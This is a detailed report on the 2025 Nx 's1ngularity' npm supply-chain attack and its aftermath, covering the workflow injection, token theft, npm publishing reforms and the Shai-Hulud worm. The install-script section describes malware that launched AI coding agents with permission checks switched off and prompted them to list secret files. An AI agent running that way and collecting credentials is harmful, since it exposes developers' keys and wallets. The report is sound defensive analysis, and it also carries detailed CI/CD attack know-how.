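# Responses to the Nx "s1ngularity" attack and its lessons for AI coding agents

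## The August 2025 attack and how it was stopped

The s1ngularity attack stole software developers' credentials through Nx, a widely used build tool for JavaScript and TypeScript. On 26 August 2025, attackers published malicious versions of Nx on npm, the main public registry of JavaScript packages. Each version contained a script that ran during installation, collected access tokens and other secrets from the machine, and posted them in a public repository on the code-hosting site GitHub. The attack is named after these repositories, which the script titled "s1ngularity-repository". The cloud-security company Wiz, in *s1ngularity's Aftermath*, counted more than 1,700 users whose secrets became public.

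The script also looked for AI coding agents on the machine. If it found one, it started the agent with permission checks switched off and prompted it to search for more files. *s1ngularity* (Kurmi, 2025), an analysis for the security company StepSecurity, described this as one of the first documented cases of malware using AI assistants for reconnaissance.

### Nx, npm and the other pieces

Nx is meant for large codebases that keep many projects in one place. It works out what a change affects and rebuilds and retests only that part, as Semgrep's *Security Alert* (2025) explains. Kurmi put its downloads at 4 million a week, while Strumpflohner's postmortem for the Nx team, *S1ngularity*, gives about 6 million weekly installs.

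npm is both a package registry, which GitHub owns, and the command-line tool that installs packages from it. Installing one package usually installs others it depends on, and any of them may contain an install script, which is code that runs on the user's machine during installation. Very few packages need one, but npm ran them all by default, which *npms defaults are bad* (2026) criticises. GitHub did not make install scripts opt-in until July 2026, a change it announced in *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026).

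Maintainers can publish a package automatically with a publishing token, a stored secret that works for whoever holds it. Nx's maintainers needed two-factor authentication to log in to npm, but not to publish with the token.

Nx kept its token on GitHub for use by GitHub Actions, GitHub's automation service. A repository can contain workflows, which are files describing jobs for GitHub to run when something happens, such as someone opening a pull request. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, and outsiders can usually open one. Each workflow run receives its own temporary token, which lets it act on the repository.

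An AI coding agent combines a language model with a program that can read files and execute commands. The attack involved three of these agents: Anthropic's Claude Code, Google's Gemini CLI and Amazon Q. All three run from the command line and have a permission-bypass mode, in which they act without asking the user to approve each step.

### How the attackers got the publishing token

The fullest account is the Nx team's security advisory, available in the vulnerability database OSV as *Malicious code in nx (npm)* (2025). It begins with a workflow that the team added on 21 August to check the format of pull request titles. The workflow pasted each title into a shell command and ran the command, so anyone able to open a pull request could run code inside Nx's automation by putting shell code in the title.

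An AI coding agent probably wrote the flawed workflow. Houwing's *GitHub Actions learnings from the recent nx hack* (2025) quotes the label "Generated with Claude Code" from it, and Snyk's *Weaponizing AI Coding Agents for Malware in the Nx Malicious Package* (2025) estimates that it had the same origin. Houwing blames the human process around it, because apparently nobody who handled the change knew the danger, and no scanner was in place.

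The title-checking workflow had no access to the npm token, so the team did not at first see how the flaw could expose any secrets. But the workflow used the `pull_request_target` trigger, which gave it the main repository's privileges even when an outsider opened the pull request. Nx's repository also still had GitHub's old default, which let workflow tokens write as well as read. GitHub had made read-only the default in February 2023, but only for new repositories, as Strumpflohner notes.

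With a token that had write access, the attackers could start a second workflow, which published Nx releases and therefore had the npm token. That workflow allowed manual starts, which a program can also trigger remotely. The attackers ran it with altered code that sent the npm token to an outside web address but published nothing. They later used the token to publish directly to npm, so their packages lacked provenance, the signed record of where a package was built that recent Nx versions carried. The missing provenance did not stop anyone from installing the packages, but Strumpflohner writes that it showed the team the releases had not come from its own pipeline.

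A post on X had publicly pointed out the injection flaw before the attack, about six hours after the team merged the workflow. *Nx Investigation Reveals GitHub Actions Workflow Exploit Led to npm Token Theft* (Gooding, 2025) identifies the post's author as the security researcher Adnan Khan. The team noticed the post the next afternoon and removed the workflow from master, the repository's main branch, within half an hour. But for this trigger, GitHub runs the workflow from the branch the pull request targets, and some outdated branches still had a copy. The attackers appear to have used one of those branches on 24 August, two days after the fix.

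This account is uncertain because the pull request no longer exists, but the evidence for it is fairly strong. GitHub's audit logs recorded the pull request and the publishing run, and on 27 August the team reproduced the attack through an outdated branch. It is less clear how much the warning helped the attackers. Gooding argues that the post gave them a head start by spelling out how to steal an npm token, but also pressed Nx to act. The dates are consistent with this, but nothing in the advisory establishes where the attackers learned of the flaw.

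Some later accounts differ. Okta's *The s1ngularity attack* (2025) dates the incident to mid-September and blames a phishing attack on npm maintainers. That looks like a mix-up with another incident. According to Datadog Security Labs' *Learnings from recent npm supply chain compromises* (2025), phishing gave attackers the account behind the debug and chalk packages on 8 September, whereas the Nx token came from the workflow exploit.

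### What the install script did

The install script, `telemetry.js`, quit immediately on Windows. On macOS and Linux, it collected credentials in ways that didn't require AI. It copied the machine's environment variables, where developers often keep keys, got the user's GitHub token from GitHub's command-line tool, and read the npm configuration file, which often holds an npm token.

The script also used AI coding agents to search more widely for files. It checked for Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Amazon Q and launched whichever it found in permission-bypass mode, using the options `--dangerously-skip-permissions`, `--yolo` and `--trust-all-tools` respectively. It then prompted the agent to list file locations in `/tmp/inventory.txt`. In the first releases, the targets included cryptocurrency wallets and private keys; in later releases, they were more generally text and configuration files.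 Because the agent only had to list locations, its task could pass for an ordinary file search. The script itself then opened every listed file and collected the contents, as the code reproduced by Snyk shows.

Finally, the script used the victim's GitHub token to create a public repository in the victim's account and uploaded the collected data to it as a single file. It encoded the file in base64, usually three times, but anyone can decode base64 without a key. The attackers, or anyone else, could then find the data by searching GitHub for the repository name.

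Wiz suggests that the attackers chose this route because it meant they didn't have to run a server that investigators might trace. It also limited the leak, because the malware uploaded nothing from machines without a GitHub token. Wiz thinks an unknown number of other users ran the malware without their secrets leaving the computer.

The script also added a shutdown command to the files that run whenever a user opens a terminal. The next terminal window would prompt the user for the system password and, if they entered it, shut the machine down.

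### The response, hour by hour

The advisory's times are in US Eastern Daylight Time, four hours behind UTC. Converting them to UTC moves the public warning to 22 August and nearly all of the response to 27 August.

| Eastern time | UTC | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 21 Aug, 4:31 PM | 21 Aug, 20:31 | Nx merges the flawed workflow |
| 21 Aug, 10:48 PM | 22 Aug, 02:48 | Public warning on X |
| 22 Aug, 3:45 PM | 22 Aug, 19:45 | Nx removes the workflow from master |
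| 24 Aug, 5:04 PM | 24 Aug, 21:04 | Attackers open the malicious pull request |
| 26 Aug, 6:32 PM | 26 Aug, 22:32 | First malicious releases on npm |
| 26 Aug, 8:30 PM | 27 Aug, 00:30 | First user report on GitHub |
| 26 Aug, 9:58 PM | 27 Aug, 01:58 | A team member notices the report |
| 26 Aug, 10:44 PM | 27 Aug, 02:44 | npm removes the malicious versions of the main package |
| 26 Aug, 11:57 PM | 27 Aug, 03:57 | Revocation of all npm tokens with publishing rights |
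| 27 Aug, 1:53 AM | 27 Aug, 05:53 | Nx posts its advisory |
| 27 Aug, 5:05 AM | 27 Aug, 09:05 | GitHub starts hiding the leaked repositories |
| 27 Aug, 6:20 AM | 27 Aug, 10:20 | npm removes two remaining packages |

The main package was exposed for 4 hours and 12 minutes. The first report came after nearly two hours, and the team didn't see it for another 88 minutes, on a Tuesday evening in the eastern United States. Seven minutes after that report, the attackers published two more malicious versions. npm removed the package 46 minutes after a team member noticed the report. A GitHub user had written to npm support four minutes before the team noticed, so it isn't clear whose message got npm to act. Datadog Security Labs criticizes npm for responding slowly, which seems harsh for the main package, since npm removed it 50 minutes after the first recorded contact.

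The complaint is stronger for two smaller packages, `@nx/key` and `@nx/enterprise-cloud`. Attackers published malicious versions of both in the first batch, and these stayed up for almost twelve hours, until 6:20 the next morning. Strumpflohner's statement that the malicious packages were active for four hours before their complete removal is right for Nx itself but not for everything the attackers released. Kurmi and Snyk give a figure of 5 hours and 20 minutes. In Kurmi's timeline, that period ends when Nx's organisation owner cut off the compromised account, more than an hour after the main package was removed.

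The stolen data stayed public for longer than the main package did. Wiz's *s1ngularity* (2025) reports that the leaked repositories were exposed for around eight hours, though the advisory's times allow about ten and a half for a victim of the very first release. Either was long enough for the attackers and others to download the files. Leaks continued after npm removed the packages, because copies remained on people's machines. GitGuardian's *The Nx s1ngularity attack inside the credential leak* (2025) dates the last leak in its data to 15:36 on 27 August, roughly half a day after npm removed the main package.

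While the team was still working out how the attackers had got in, it disabled its publishing workflows and outside contributors' access. By noon Eastern time on 27 August, it had moved its packages to trusted publishing, which needs no stored token. The team learned of the malicious commit only at 1:23 PM. At 3:14 PM, after reproducing the attack, it removed the flawed workflow from every remaining branch.

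### Infection through Nx Console

Some victims had no project that used Nx but had installed Nx Console, an Nx extension for the code editor VS Code. When the extension started, it checked the version number of the latest Nx release by downloading and installing that release, which ran its install script. Opening the editor between 6:37 and 10:44 PM Eastern time on 26 August (22:37 to 02:44 UTC) could be enough to infect a machine. Wiz found that the malware had often reached developers' machines through the extension.

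The sources disagree about which versions of the extension did this. The Nx team lists 18.6.30 to 18.65.1, while Kurmi, relying on a comment in Nx's issue tracker, lists 18.63.x to 18.65.x. The "18.6.30" may be a typo for 18.63.0. The team learned of the problem at 3:33 AM on 27 August and five hours later released version 18.66.0, which no longer performs the check. The extension for JetBrains editors was not affected.

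In August 2025, the Nx Console extension fetched a package that contained malicious code, but had none of its own. The extension itself was compromised in a separate incident in May 2026, which Hsu describes in *Postmortem*.

### What users had to check and replace

The Nx team told all users to check their GitHub security log for a newly created repository with "s1ngularity-repository" in its name, because GitHub might already have hidden or deleted the repository itself. It also told them to look for `/tmp/inventory.txt` and for the shutdown command in their terminal start-up files. Finding the inventory file meant that the malware had run, but an infected machine without a working AI agent might never have it. Semgrep suggested also checking npm's logs and Claude Code's saved session histories, where the malicious prompt might appear.

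Anyone who found a leaked repository was advised to download its file before deleting the repository, and the team offered to help decode the file so that victims could see what they had lost. Victims then had to replace their credentials. On GitHub, they had to revoke the command-line tool's access in their account settings, which cancelled the old token, and then log in again to create a new one. The advisory also called for new npm tokens and passwords, and Wiz recommended replacing SSH keys, API keys and any secrets held in environment variables. An existing cryptocurrency wallet's key can't be changed, so Wiz told owners of exposed wallets to move their funds to new ones.

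Users also had to clean their machines by uninstalling the malicious version and clearing their package managers' caches. Companies that kept internal copies of npm packages had to purge those too. Kurmi advised victims to consider reinstalling the whole system.

The advice did not reach everyone who needed it. The Nx team posted notices in the leaked repositories, but the repositories were in developers' personal accounts, where their employers would not see the notices. When Wiz contacted more than 50 major organisations directly, the vast majority said they had not known the attack affected them.

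## Changes to Nx's workflows and to publishing on npm

The Nx team made most of its fixes within a day of the first malicious release. The table lists each weakness and its fix, based on the team's advisory in OSV and Strumpflohner's postmortem.

| Weakness | What Nx changed |
|---|---|
| A workflow ran code that outsiders put in a pull request title | Removed the workflow from master and turned on CodeQL, GitHub's code scanner (22 August) |
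| Old branches still contained the workflow | Rebased those branches, which removed it (27 August) |
| Outsiders' pull requests could start workflows | A team member must approve every such run, not only a newcomer's first (27 August) |
| A stored npm token could publish packages | Moved to trusted publishing and set all packages to refuse tokens (27 August) |
| Nobody had to confirm a release | Added a manual approval with two-factor authentication to the release pipeline |
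| Nx Console installed the latest Nx to read its version number | Stopped the installation (27 August), then added provenance checks wherever Nx or Nx Console runs the latest Nx |

Code scanning and the approval rule are weaker protections than they look. The team turned on CodeQL seven minutes after removing the workflow from master. The scan found no critical vulnerabilities and didn't flag the copies on old branches, though CodeQL should help the team catch a similar flaw before merging it. The approval rule alone probably wouldn't have stopped the attack, because the flawed workflow used the `pull_request_target` trigger, which Strumpflohner notes bypasses the normal restrictions on outsiders' workflows.

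It is unclear whether Nx also changed the read/write default for workflow tokens, since neither the postmortem nor the advisory lists this among the measures taken. Strumpflohner names the default as one of three conditions that made the attack possible and tells readers where to check their own setting. The first repair Houwing recommends is switching the default to read-only. With a read-only token, the attackers could still have run code through the pull request title, but they probably couldn't have created a branch or started the publishing workflow.

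### How trusted publishing works

npm introduced trusted publishing on 31 July 2025, less than four weeks before the attack. GitHub (2025) describes the set-up, and Zorz (2026), in *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover*, explains the exchange of credentials:

1. A maintainer tells npm which repository and workflow file may publish the package. The maintainer can also name an environment, a GitHub setting that can require a reviewer's approval before a job runs.
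2. When the workflow runs, GitHub issues it a signed identity token through OpenID Connect (OIDC), a protocol for proving identity to another service.
3. npm compares the identity token with the maintainer's settings.
4. If they match, npm exchanges the identity token for a publishing credential that expires within minutes.
5. The workflow publishes the package, and npm's command-line tool attaches provenance automatically.

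According to npm's documentation, the registry still accepts tokens and manual publishing after a package sets up trusted publishing, so Nx had to disallow tokens separately.

Even then, trusted publishing might not have stopped the August attack. The attackers could already run Nx's publishing workflow with altered code, so with no npm token to steal, they could have tried to publish the malicious packages from inside that run. This is an inference, but attackers did something similar to Red Hat on 1 June 2026. BoostSecurity's *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch* describes how they used a compromised maintainer account to push a counterfeit release workflow to short-lived branches. npm accepted the workflow's identity, and the attackers published more than 30 packages containing a worm. Trusted publishing checked the workflow's filename, but not whether it ran from a protected branch.

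Nx's manual approval is a better defence against this, as long as an attacker can't bypass it by deleting the approval step from the workflow. Naming a protected environment in npm's settings should prevent that, because npm would reject a run from outside the environment.

### Why provenance did not block the malicious versions

Missing provenance was a sign that the malicious Nx versions were not legitimate, but npm provides provenance as information and does not require it for installation. The registry accepted the releases because the token was valid. To notice the problem, a user would have had to check for provenance and know that earlier versions had it. Nx's new provenance checks do this automatically, but only when Nx or Nx Console runs the latest Nx.

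Missing provenance is still useful to investigators. GitHub writes that when a package stops using trusted publishing, the community sees a reason to check for stolen credentials. If the attackers had published from inside Nx's own workflow, the team would not have had that clue.

### GitHub's plan of September 2025

GitHub announced stricter rules for all of npm after Shai-Hulud, a self-spreading worm, infected more than 500 packages in September 2025. GitHub's *Our plan for a more secure npm supply chain* allowed three ways to publish:

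- from a maintainer's own machine, with two-factor authentication
- with a granular token, whose permissions the maintainer can restrict, lasting at most seven days
- through trusted publishing

GitHub also planned to abolish the older "classic" tokens and replace time-based login codes with methods that resist phishing. It had intended to let projects adopt trusted publishing at their own pace, but decided that attackers would not wait for them to do so.

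Maintainers mostly supported the direction of GitHub's plan but objected to gaps in it. Gooding (2025) collected their complaints in *Package Maintainers Call for Improvements to GitHub's New npm Security Plan*. Wesley Todd wanted two-factor approval for automated releases, which the plan lacked. Others pointed out that trusted publishing worked only with GitHub Actions and GitLab, so companies using CircleCI, Jenkins or their own servers might have no workable replacement for classic tokens. Samuel Attard, who maintains the desktop-app framework Electron, had more than 50 packages to migrate. Attard also warned of a "downgrade" attack, in which someone who gets into a maintainer's npm account switches off trusted publishing, and argued that adopting it should be irreversible.

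Jordan Harband doubted that shorter token lifetimes would have prevented any real incident, since attackers tend to use tokens soon after stealing them. The Nx attack supports his view. The attackers published about 49 hours after the run that apparently exposed the token, and a seven-day token stolen at a random point in its life would have had roughly a 70% chance of still working by then. Attackers facing a deadline could also have moved faster. Eric Cornelissen warned that shorter lifetimes could also do harm, because developers who must keep replacing tokens may give the new ones overly broad permissions to save effort.

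GitHub enforced milder changes than it had planned. The first took effect on 13 October 2025, according to GitHub's discussion thread. According to GitHub's *Strengthening npm security* (2025), new tokens with write access lasted seven days by default, but maintainers could choose up to 90 days. The previous default was 30 days, with no maximum. GitHub also stopped users from setting up new time-based login codes. It scheduled the end of classic tokens for mid-November, and later confirmed that it had revoked them and made two-factor authentication the default for new packages.

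GitHub addressed several of the objections in 2026. In February, it let maintainers configure trusted publishing for many packages at once (*npm bulk trusted publishing config and script security now generally available*, 2026). In April, it added support for CircleCI (*npm trusted publishing now supports CircleCI*, 2026). Until September, each package could have only one trusted-publishing configuration, and some maintainers kept a long-lived token for releases that it didn't cover. GitHub then removed that limit (*Multiple trusted publishing configurations for npm*, 2026).

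npm offers granular tokens that bypass two-factor authentication, and GitHub does not expect to stop them from publishing directly before about January 2027. Until then, someone who steals such a token in a theft like Nx's can publish to any package that accepts it. GitHub scheduled a narrower restriction for early August 2026, which stops these tokens from changing a package's trusted-publishing settings. This limits Attard's downgrade attack, but an intruder who can also pass the two-factor check can still carry it out.

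### GitHub's 2026 changes and the Nx attack

In July 2026, GitHub summarised the protections it had added to npm and GitHub Actions since March. InfoQ (2026) points out that many change defaults, so they protect projects whose maintainers never look at the settings. The assessments below of how these protections would have affected the Nx attack are inferences from the attack's known steps.

Many attacks work because a privileged workflow downloads and runs code from an outsider's pull request. GitHub changed its standard checkout action in June so that it no longer fetches such code in the most commonly exploited situations, unless the maintainer opts out. This would not have stopped the injection at Nx, because the malicious code was in the pull request's title and the workflow could run it without checking anything out.

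Since June, maintainers have been able to use workflow execution policies to restrict who may start workflows and which triggers are allowed. A ban on `pull_request_target` would probably have stopped the attack at its first step, even on the forgotten branches. But the policy is optional, and the Nx team might not have banned the trigger, since they had chosen it without realising what it allowed.

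In June, the cache became read-only for workflows started by less trusted triggers, so they can no longer alter the stored files they share with more privileged workflows. The Nx attackers did not need this route because they could start the publishing workflow directly.

Staged publishing, introduced in May, holds a new version on npm until a maintainer approves it with two-factor authentication. This also gives Todd much of the missing check on automated releases. Since September, maintainers have been able to approve a version only after npm has finished scanning it for malware. If Nx had also blocked the stolen token from publishing directly, staged publishing would have protected it more reliably than any of the other changes, because the token could have produced only a release awaiting approval. Staged publishing is also optional.

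npm v12, released in July, turned install scripts off by default. GitHub's *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12* (2026) explains that users approve packages with a command and save the approved list in the project. This would have stopped `telemetry.js` from running for anyone on v12 who had not already allowed Nx's scripts. It does not protect people on older versions, and the attackers could have avoided it by hiding the code in Nx itself, where it would have run the next time someone used the tool.

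In July, Dependabot, GitHub's update service, began waiting until a release is at least three days old before proposing it, except for security fixes. With this wait, Dependabot would not have proposed any of the malicious Nx versions, because npm removed them all within twelve hours. The wait doesn't affect people who install packages by hand, and it would not have stopped Nx Console from fetching the latest version.

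GitHub is also testing a firewall for Actions. The preview version records outgoing network traffic but can't block it. It might have shown Nx's npm token being sent to an unfamiliar address.

### The TanStack and Nx Console compromises of May 2026

The most direct test of Nx's repairs began with an attack on TanStack, a family of JavaScript libraries. On 11 May 2026, attackers published 84 malicious versions of 42 TanStack packages. They combined a `pull_request_target` flaw with a poisoned cache and extracted an OIDC token from TanStack's automation. They then published through TanStack's trusted-publishing set-up, so every version carried valid provenance. GitHub had advertised in 2025 that trusted-publishing credentials "cannot be exfiltrated or reused". The attack showed that making these credentials short-lived doesn't help much when the attacker is already inside the workflow.

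An Nx contributor installed one of these packages 77 minutes after its release, while working on an unrelated project. The malware took the contributor's GitHub token, and the attackers were active in Nx's repositories for a week without anyone noticing. On 18 May they published a malicious version (18.95.0) of the Nx Console editor extension under the contributor's name. It stole credentials from password managers, cloud services and developer tools, and installed a backdoor.

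Hsu's postmortem names four root causes and argues that removing any one would have broken the chain:

1. **The TanStack compromise.** Valid provenance made the malicious packages indistinguishable from legitimate releases, so waiting before installing new versions was the only defence left to users.
2. **A safeguard that silently failed.** The project's settings told the package manager pnpm to reject anything less than seven days old. But the project used pnpm 10.14, which predates that feature and ignored the setting without a warning.
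3. **A readable GitHub token.** Any program running under the contributor's account could get the token from GitHub's command-line tool.
4. **Releases by one person.** Any core contributor could publish Nx Console without a second person's approval.

Two of these repeat lessons from August 2025. The s1ngularity malware had also taken GitHub tokens from the command-line tool, and Strumpflohner wrote afterwards that Nx had acted to secure its engineers' use of it. Hsu explains that engineers were supposed to run the tool through a password manager, but nobody checked whether they did. Nx had also added release approval to its main repositories but overlooked Nx Console. The attackers did not compromise the main `nx` package. The approval rule may have protected it, though Hsu reports no attempt to publish it.

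Hsu says users were exposed for about 11 minutes on Microsoft's Visual Studio Marketplace and 36 on Open VSX, an alternative marketplace. The 11 minutes seem to be counted from a notification email rather than from the upload. In Hsu's timeline, Microsoft registered the upload at 12:30 UTC, and a maintainer received the routine email at 12:36 and withdrew the extension at 12:47, 17 minutes after the upload. Open VSX sends no such emails, and the maintainer thought to check it only afterwards.

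The number of victims is much less certain. Microsoft recorded 28 installs, and Open VSX recorded 41 downloads from 21 IP addresses. Nx's data showed about 6,000 activations of the malicious version. One installation can produce several activations because each start of the extension counts as one, but 28 installations could hardly produce 6,000 within minutes. Hsu suggests that Microsoft's figure may leave out updates to existing copies. That seems more likely, since editors can update extensions automatically, but Nx and Microsoft had not reconciled the figures when Hsu wrote.

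Nx now requires a second person to approve each Nx Console release. It also monitors its GitHub logs for suspicious events and forbids direct use of GitHub's command-line tool on developers' machines. The month after the TanStack attack, GitHub introduced a read-only cache, which addresses the cache poisoning. npm v12 would not have protected the Nx contributor, who was using pnpm.

### Further attacks on trusted publishing

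Attackers continued to publish malware with valid provenance. Socket's *OpenAPI React Query Codegen Compromised in Mini Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* (2026) reported ten such versions of a code-generation package on 28 August. They were part of a later Shai-Hulud campaign, and The CyberSec Guru, a less established source, traces them to a workflow that ran when someone commented on a pull request. Mascellino's *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* (2026) reported that in September the security company CloudSEK linked another compromised package with valid provenance to the GHAPPIER campaign.

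In these cases, accurate provenance could still fail to protect anyone. Provenance identifies the repository and workflow that built a package, so an attacker who controls the workflow can get a genuine record for a malicious package.

In October 2026, researchers at Bloom Security disclosed a flaw in trusted publishing. npm identified a newly configured repository by its name rather than by the permanent number GitHub assigns it. If a maintainer renamed, moved or deleted the repository, an attacker could claim the old name, add a workflow with the expected filename and publish the package. The Hacker News' *GitHub Tightens npm Publishing After Flaw Left 1,500+ Packages Vulnerable to Hijacking* (2026) explains that the attack worked only if the repository had never published a version of the package through trusted publishing. After the first successful release, npm tied the configuration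 to the permanent number. Nx had already been publishing this way, so its main packages were probably safe.

Bloom counted more than 1,500 exposed packages, which together have over a million downloads a month. Its researchers carried out the whole attack on a package they owned, and the resulting release had valid provenance naming the second repository. Bloom's Golan Myers told Zorz that it is unknown whether anyone used the flaw maliciously. *npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers* (Adebayo, 2026) mentions that Bloom blocked a customer's AI agent from installing one of the exposed packages. This shows that agents do try to install such packages, but not that this one contained malware.

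Bloom reported the flaw on 6 June, and GitHub confirmed it three days later but did not announce a fix until 2 October. A new trusted-publishing configuration now expires after 48 hours unless the maintainer publishes with it, which leaves far less time for someone else to take over an unused one. npm also rejects trusted-publishing requests from workflows triggered by comments, the route The CyberSec Guru describes for the August attack. It already rejected requests from workflows triggered by `pull_request_target`. That restriction would probably not have stopped the Nx attackers from using trusted publishing, because Nx's publishing workflow had a different trigger.

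## The stolen credentials and the Shai-Hulud worm

Removing the malicious packages stopped most new infections, but the attackers already had copies of the credentials. A stolen token works until it expires or someone revokes it, even if the repository where it leaked is hidden. GitGuardian counted nearly 1,400 leaked repositories at the peak and thinks the attackers probably downloaded them all before GitHub took them down. It also thinks many victims left their credentials active because they didn't know about the leak.

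### How long the stolen tokens worked

Wiz collected leaked data for over a thousand of the more than 1,700 affected users, all of whom had lost at least a GitHub token. Almost 90% of the leaked GitHub tokens still worked on the morning of 28 August, about a day after GitHub began hiding the repositories, and almost 80% still worked on the evening of 29 August. GitHub then carried out a mass revocation before the evening of 30 August, and the share fell to roughly 5%.

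In the nearly three days before GitHub began revoking the stolen tokens, only about a fifth had stopped working. GitHub might have prevented much of what followed by revoking them on 27 August, since it could tell from the repositories it hid which accounts had lost tokens. Wiz doesn't explain the delay, but one possible reason is that revoking a token without warning breaks whatever its owner uses it for.

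The mass revocation seems to have missed many npm tokens, even though GitHub owns npm. When Wiz wrote, after the end of August, more than 40% of the leaked npm tokens it knew of still worked. That was almost 100 tokens, so Wiz knew of fewer than 250 in total.

GitGuardian found 2,349 distinct secrets in 1,079 repositories, which fits Wiz's figure of over 2,000. Neither number covers all 1,700 users, so the full loss was probably larger. GitGuardian also reports that only half of the secrets were still valid. This is compatible with Wiz's figure of 90%, which is for GitHub tokens alone, whereas GitGuardian's covers every kind of secret, including keys for Amazon Web Services and OpenAI.

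### The second and third phases

On 28 August, attackers began using the stolen GitHub tokens to make victims' private repositories public. They renamed each one "s1ngularity-repository-" followed by five random letters. Wiz counted at least 480 compromised accounts, two-thirds of them belonging to organisations, and over 6,700 exposed repositories. One organisation had more than 700 exposed.

GitGuardian counted 10,767 repositories, many more than Wiz did. Neither company explains the difference, but Wiz gives its figures as minimums. GitGuardian also tracks GitHub's public event log, which records every repository that becomes public, so it may have counted some that GitHub removed before Wiz looked.

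GitGuardian found 82,901 secrets in these repositories, in addition to the 2,349 from the first phase. Most no longer worked, but 11,168 were still valid, about ten times as many as in the first phase. By this measure, most of the exposure came after npm had removed the malicious packages. Attackers caused it with tokens that GitHub could have revoked.

The third phase began on the evening of 31 August. Two compromised accounts published more than 500 of a single organisation's repositories, adding "_bak" to their names. GitHub had finished its mass revocation by then, so the attackers must have kept another way into the two accounts or held tokens that the revocation missed.

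### How one token led to control of a company's AWS account

Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* (2026) describes what one stolen token made possible. Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, investigated a break-in at an unnamed company by a group that Google calls UNC6426. It went as follows:

1. An employee opened a code editor that had the Nx Console extension, which installed the malicious Nx release. The malware posted the employee's GitHub token in a public repository, and someone used it that day to enter the company's GitHub.
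2. Two days later, UNC6426 searched the company's automated workflows for secrets. It found the credentials of a service account, which is an account for programs rather than people.
3. On the third day, UNC6426 used the service account to get temporary AWS credentials. The company had set up AWS to trust its GitHub workflows through OIDC.
4. These credentials belonged to a role for deploying software, which also had permission to create new roles. UNC6426 created one with full administrator rights.

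The whole chain took less than 72 hours. UNC6426 then read stored files, shut down production servers and databases, and made all the company's internal GitHub repositories public. The company noticed on the third day and quickly removed the intruders.

Limiting the deployment role would have helped most. Google Cloud recommends letting such a role update existing infrastructure but not create administrator roles, and requiring a second approval for changes to permissions. UNC6426 could still have misused the role's ordinary powers, but it would not have gained control of the whole account this way. Earlier in the attack, limiting the employee's token to a few repositories might have kept UNC6426 from reaching the workflow that exposed the service account.

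As in the later TanStack attack, OIDC left no permanent key to steal but didn't protect against someone who could run the workflows.

GitHub's mass revocation probably came too late for this company. Google Cloud does not give the dates, but Nx Console could install the malicious release only during about four hours on the night of 26–27 August. UNC6426 therefore had administrator rights by the early hours of 30 August, UTC, around the time of the revocation or before it. It had also moved to the service account by then, so revoking the employee's token would not have ended its access.

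AI had a smaller part in this than Google Cloud's summary suggests. The summary describes attackers using language models to get from a developer's machine to full cloud access. In the detailed account, AI was used only to search for files on the employee's computer, and UNC6426 did the rest with conventional tools.

### The first Shai-Hulud worm

On 14 September 2025, 19 days after the Nx attack, a worm began spreading through npm. Securelist's *Massive npm infection* (2025), from the security company Kaspersky, explains how it copied itself. When someone installed an infected package, an install script searched the machine for an npm token. If it found one, it added the worm to the token owner's 20 most downloaded packages and published them as new versions. Anyone who installed those versions could spread the worm in the same way.

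The worm also stole secrets and posted them in a public repository named "Shai-Hulud" in the victim's GitHub account. It added a workflow to the victim's other repositories to collect their secrets, and it published copies of organisations' private repositories.

Reports of the worm's size differ because some count packages and others count versions. JFrog's *Shai-Hulud npm supply chain attack* gives 164 packages and 338 infected versions by the end of the first day. Krebs on Security (2025) reported at least 187 packages on 16 September. The clearest later count, from Kaspersky, is 190 packages and 530 versions, according to EngineerIT's *Kaspersky shares details about the npm Shai-Hulud worm supply chain attack*. CISA's *Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem* (2025) and GitHub's announcement both give the widely repeated figure of more than 500 packages, which is therefore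 probably a count of versions. Kaspersky's own Securelist article also gives the number of versions as the number of packages.

The worm infected far more packages than the Nx attack but seems to have leaked fewer secrets. Wiz's *Shai-Hulud* (2025) initially found 36 users with exposed secrets and 8 whose private repositories had become public. GitGuardian counted 278 leaked secrets, according to SecurityWeek, and victims or providers quickly revoked most of them. JFrog found that some versions of the worm made the "Shai-Hulud" repository private, so these counts may miss some cases. The worm also sent secrets to a free web service that shut off after 100 messages. GitHub stopped the worm from copying itself by removing the infected releases and blocking uploads that contained known traces of the malware.

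The two attacks compare as follows:

| | Nx malware | First Shai-Hulud worm |
|---|---|---|
| How it spread | Through Nx packages that the attackers published | By publishing itself in victims' own packages |
| How it found secrets | Fixed locations, plus a search by AI coding agents | Fixed locations, plus TruffleHog, a conventional secret scanner |
| Where it put them | A public repository in the victim's account | The same, plus an outside web address |
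| Private repositories | Attackers exposed them later with stolen tokens | The worm exposed them automatically |
| Systems affected | macOS and Linux | Mainly macOS and Linux |

TruffleHog suited the worm better than an AI agent would have. ReversingLabs notes that it recognises more than 800 types of secret. It also works without a working AI tool on the victim's machine and doesn't refuse suspicious requests. The AI search in the Nx attack had found few working secrets, though nobody has shown that this influenced the worm's design.

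AI may have helped to write the Shai-Hulud worm. Unit 42 (2025), the research team of Palo Alto Networks, has "moderate confidence" that a language model generated one of the worm's scripts, because of the comments and emojis in the code. Wiz also thinks one version of the worm looks AI-generated.

### Evidence linking the worm to the Nx theft

Wiz concluded that the worm was "directly downstream" of the Nx attack. It says the attackers used stolen GitHub tokens to get npm tokens, which they then used to infect packages. Its main evidence is that the first packages to spread the worm included several from known victims of the Nx theft. Wiz is a little more cautious in its threat database, where it "estimates" this connection.

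The overlap is good evidence. npm hosts millions of packages, while Wiz knew of fewer than 250 npm tokens from the Nx theft, so several matches among the first infected packages would be a surprising coincidence. Nx users are more likely than most people to publish packages, which makes a coincidence somewhat less surprising. Wiz doesn't name the overlapping victims or say how many there were, so the claim is hard to check.

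ramimac (2025), in *Shai-Hulud*, is more specific about the tokens. This short note states that the worm's attacker used npm tokens from the Nx leak, and only suspects that GitHub tokens provided more of them. But it reports the same 36 repositories as Wiz and may come from the same investigation, so it shouldn't count as independent confirmation. Datadog Security Labs also attributes the worm to tokens that Nx victims had failed to replace, without adding evidence of its own.

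Unit 42 thinks the worm may instead have started with phishing emails that asked npm users to update their two-factor authentication. Krebs on Security notes that the worm appeared just days after such a campaign, but Unit 42 doesn't connect the emails to any of the first infected packages. Both explanations could be partly right, because the attackers could have started the worm from several accounts and obtained the tokens in different ways.

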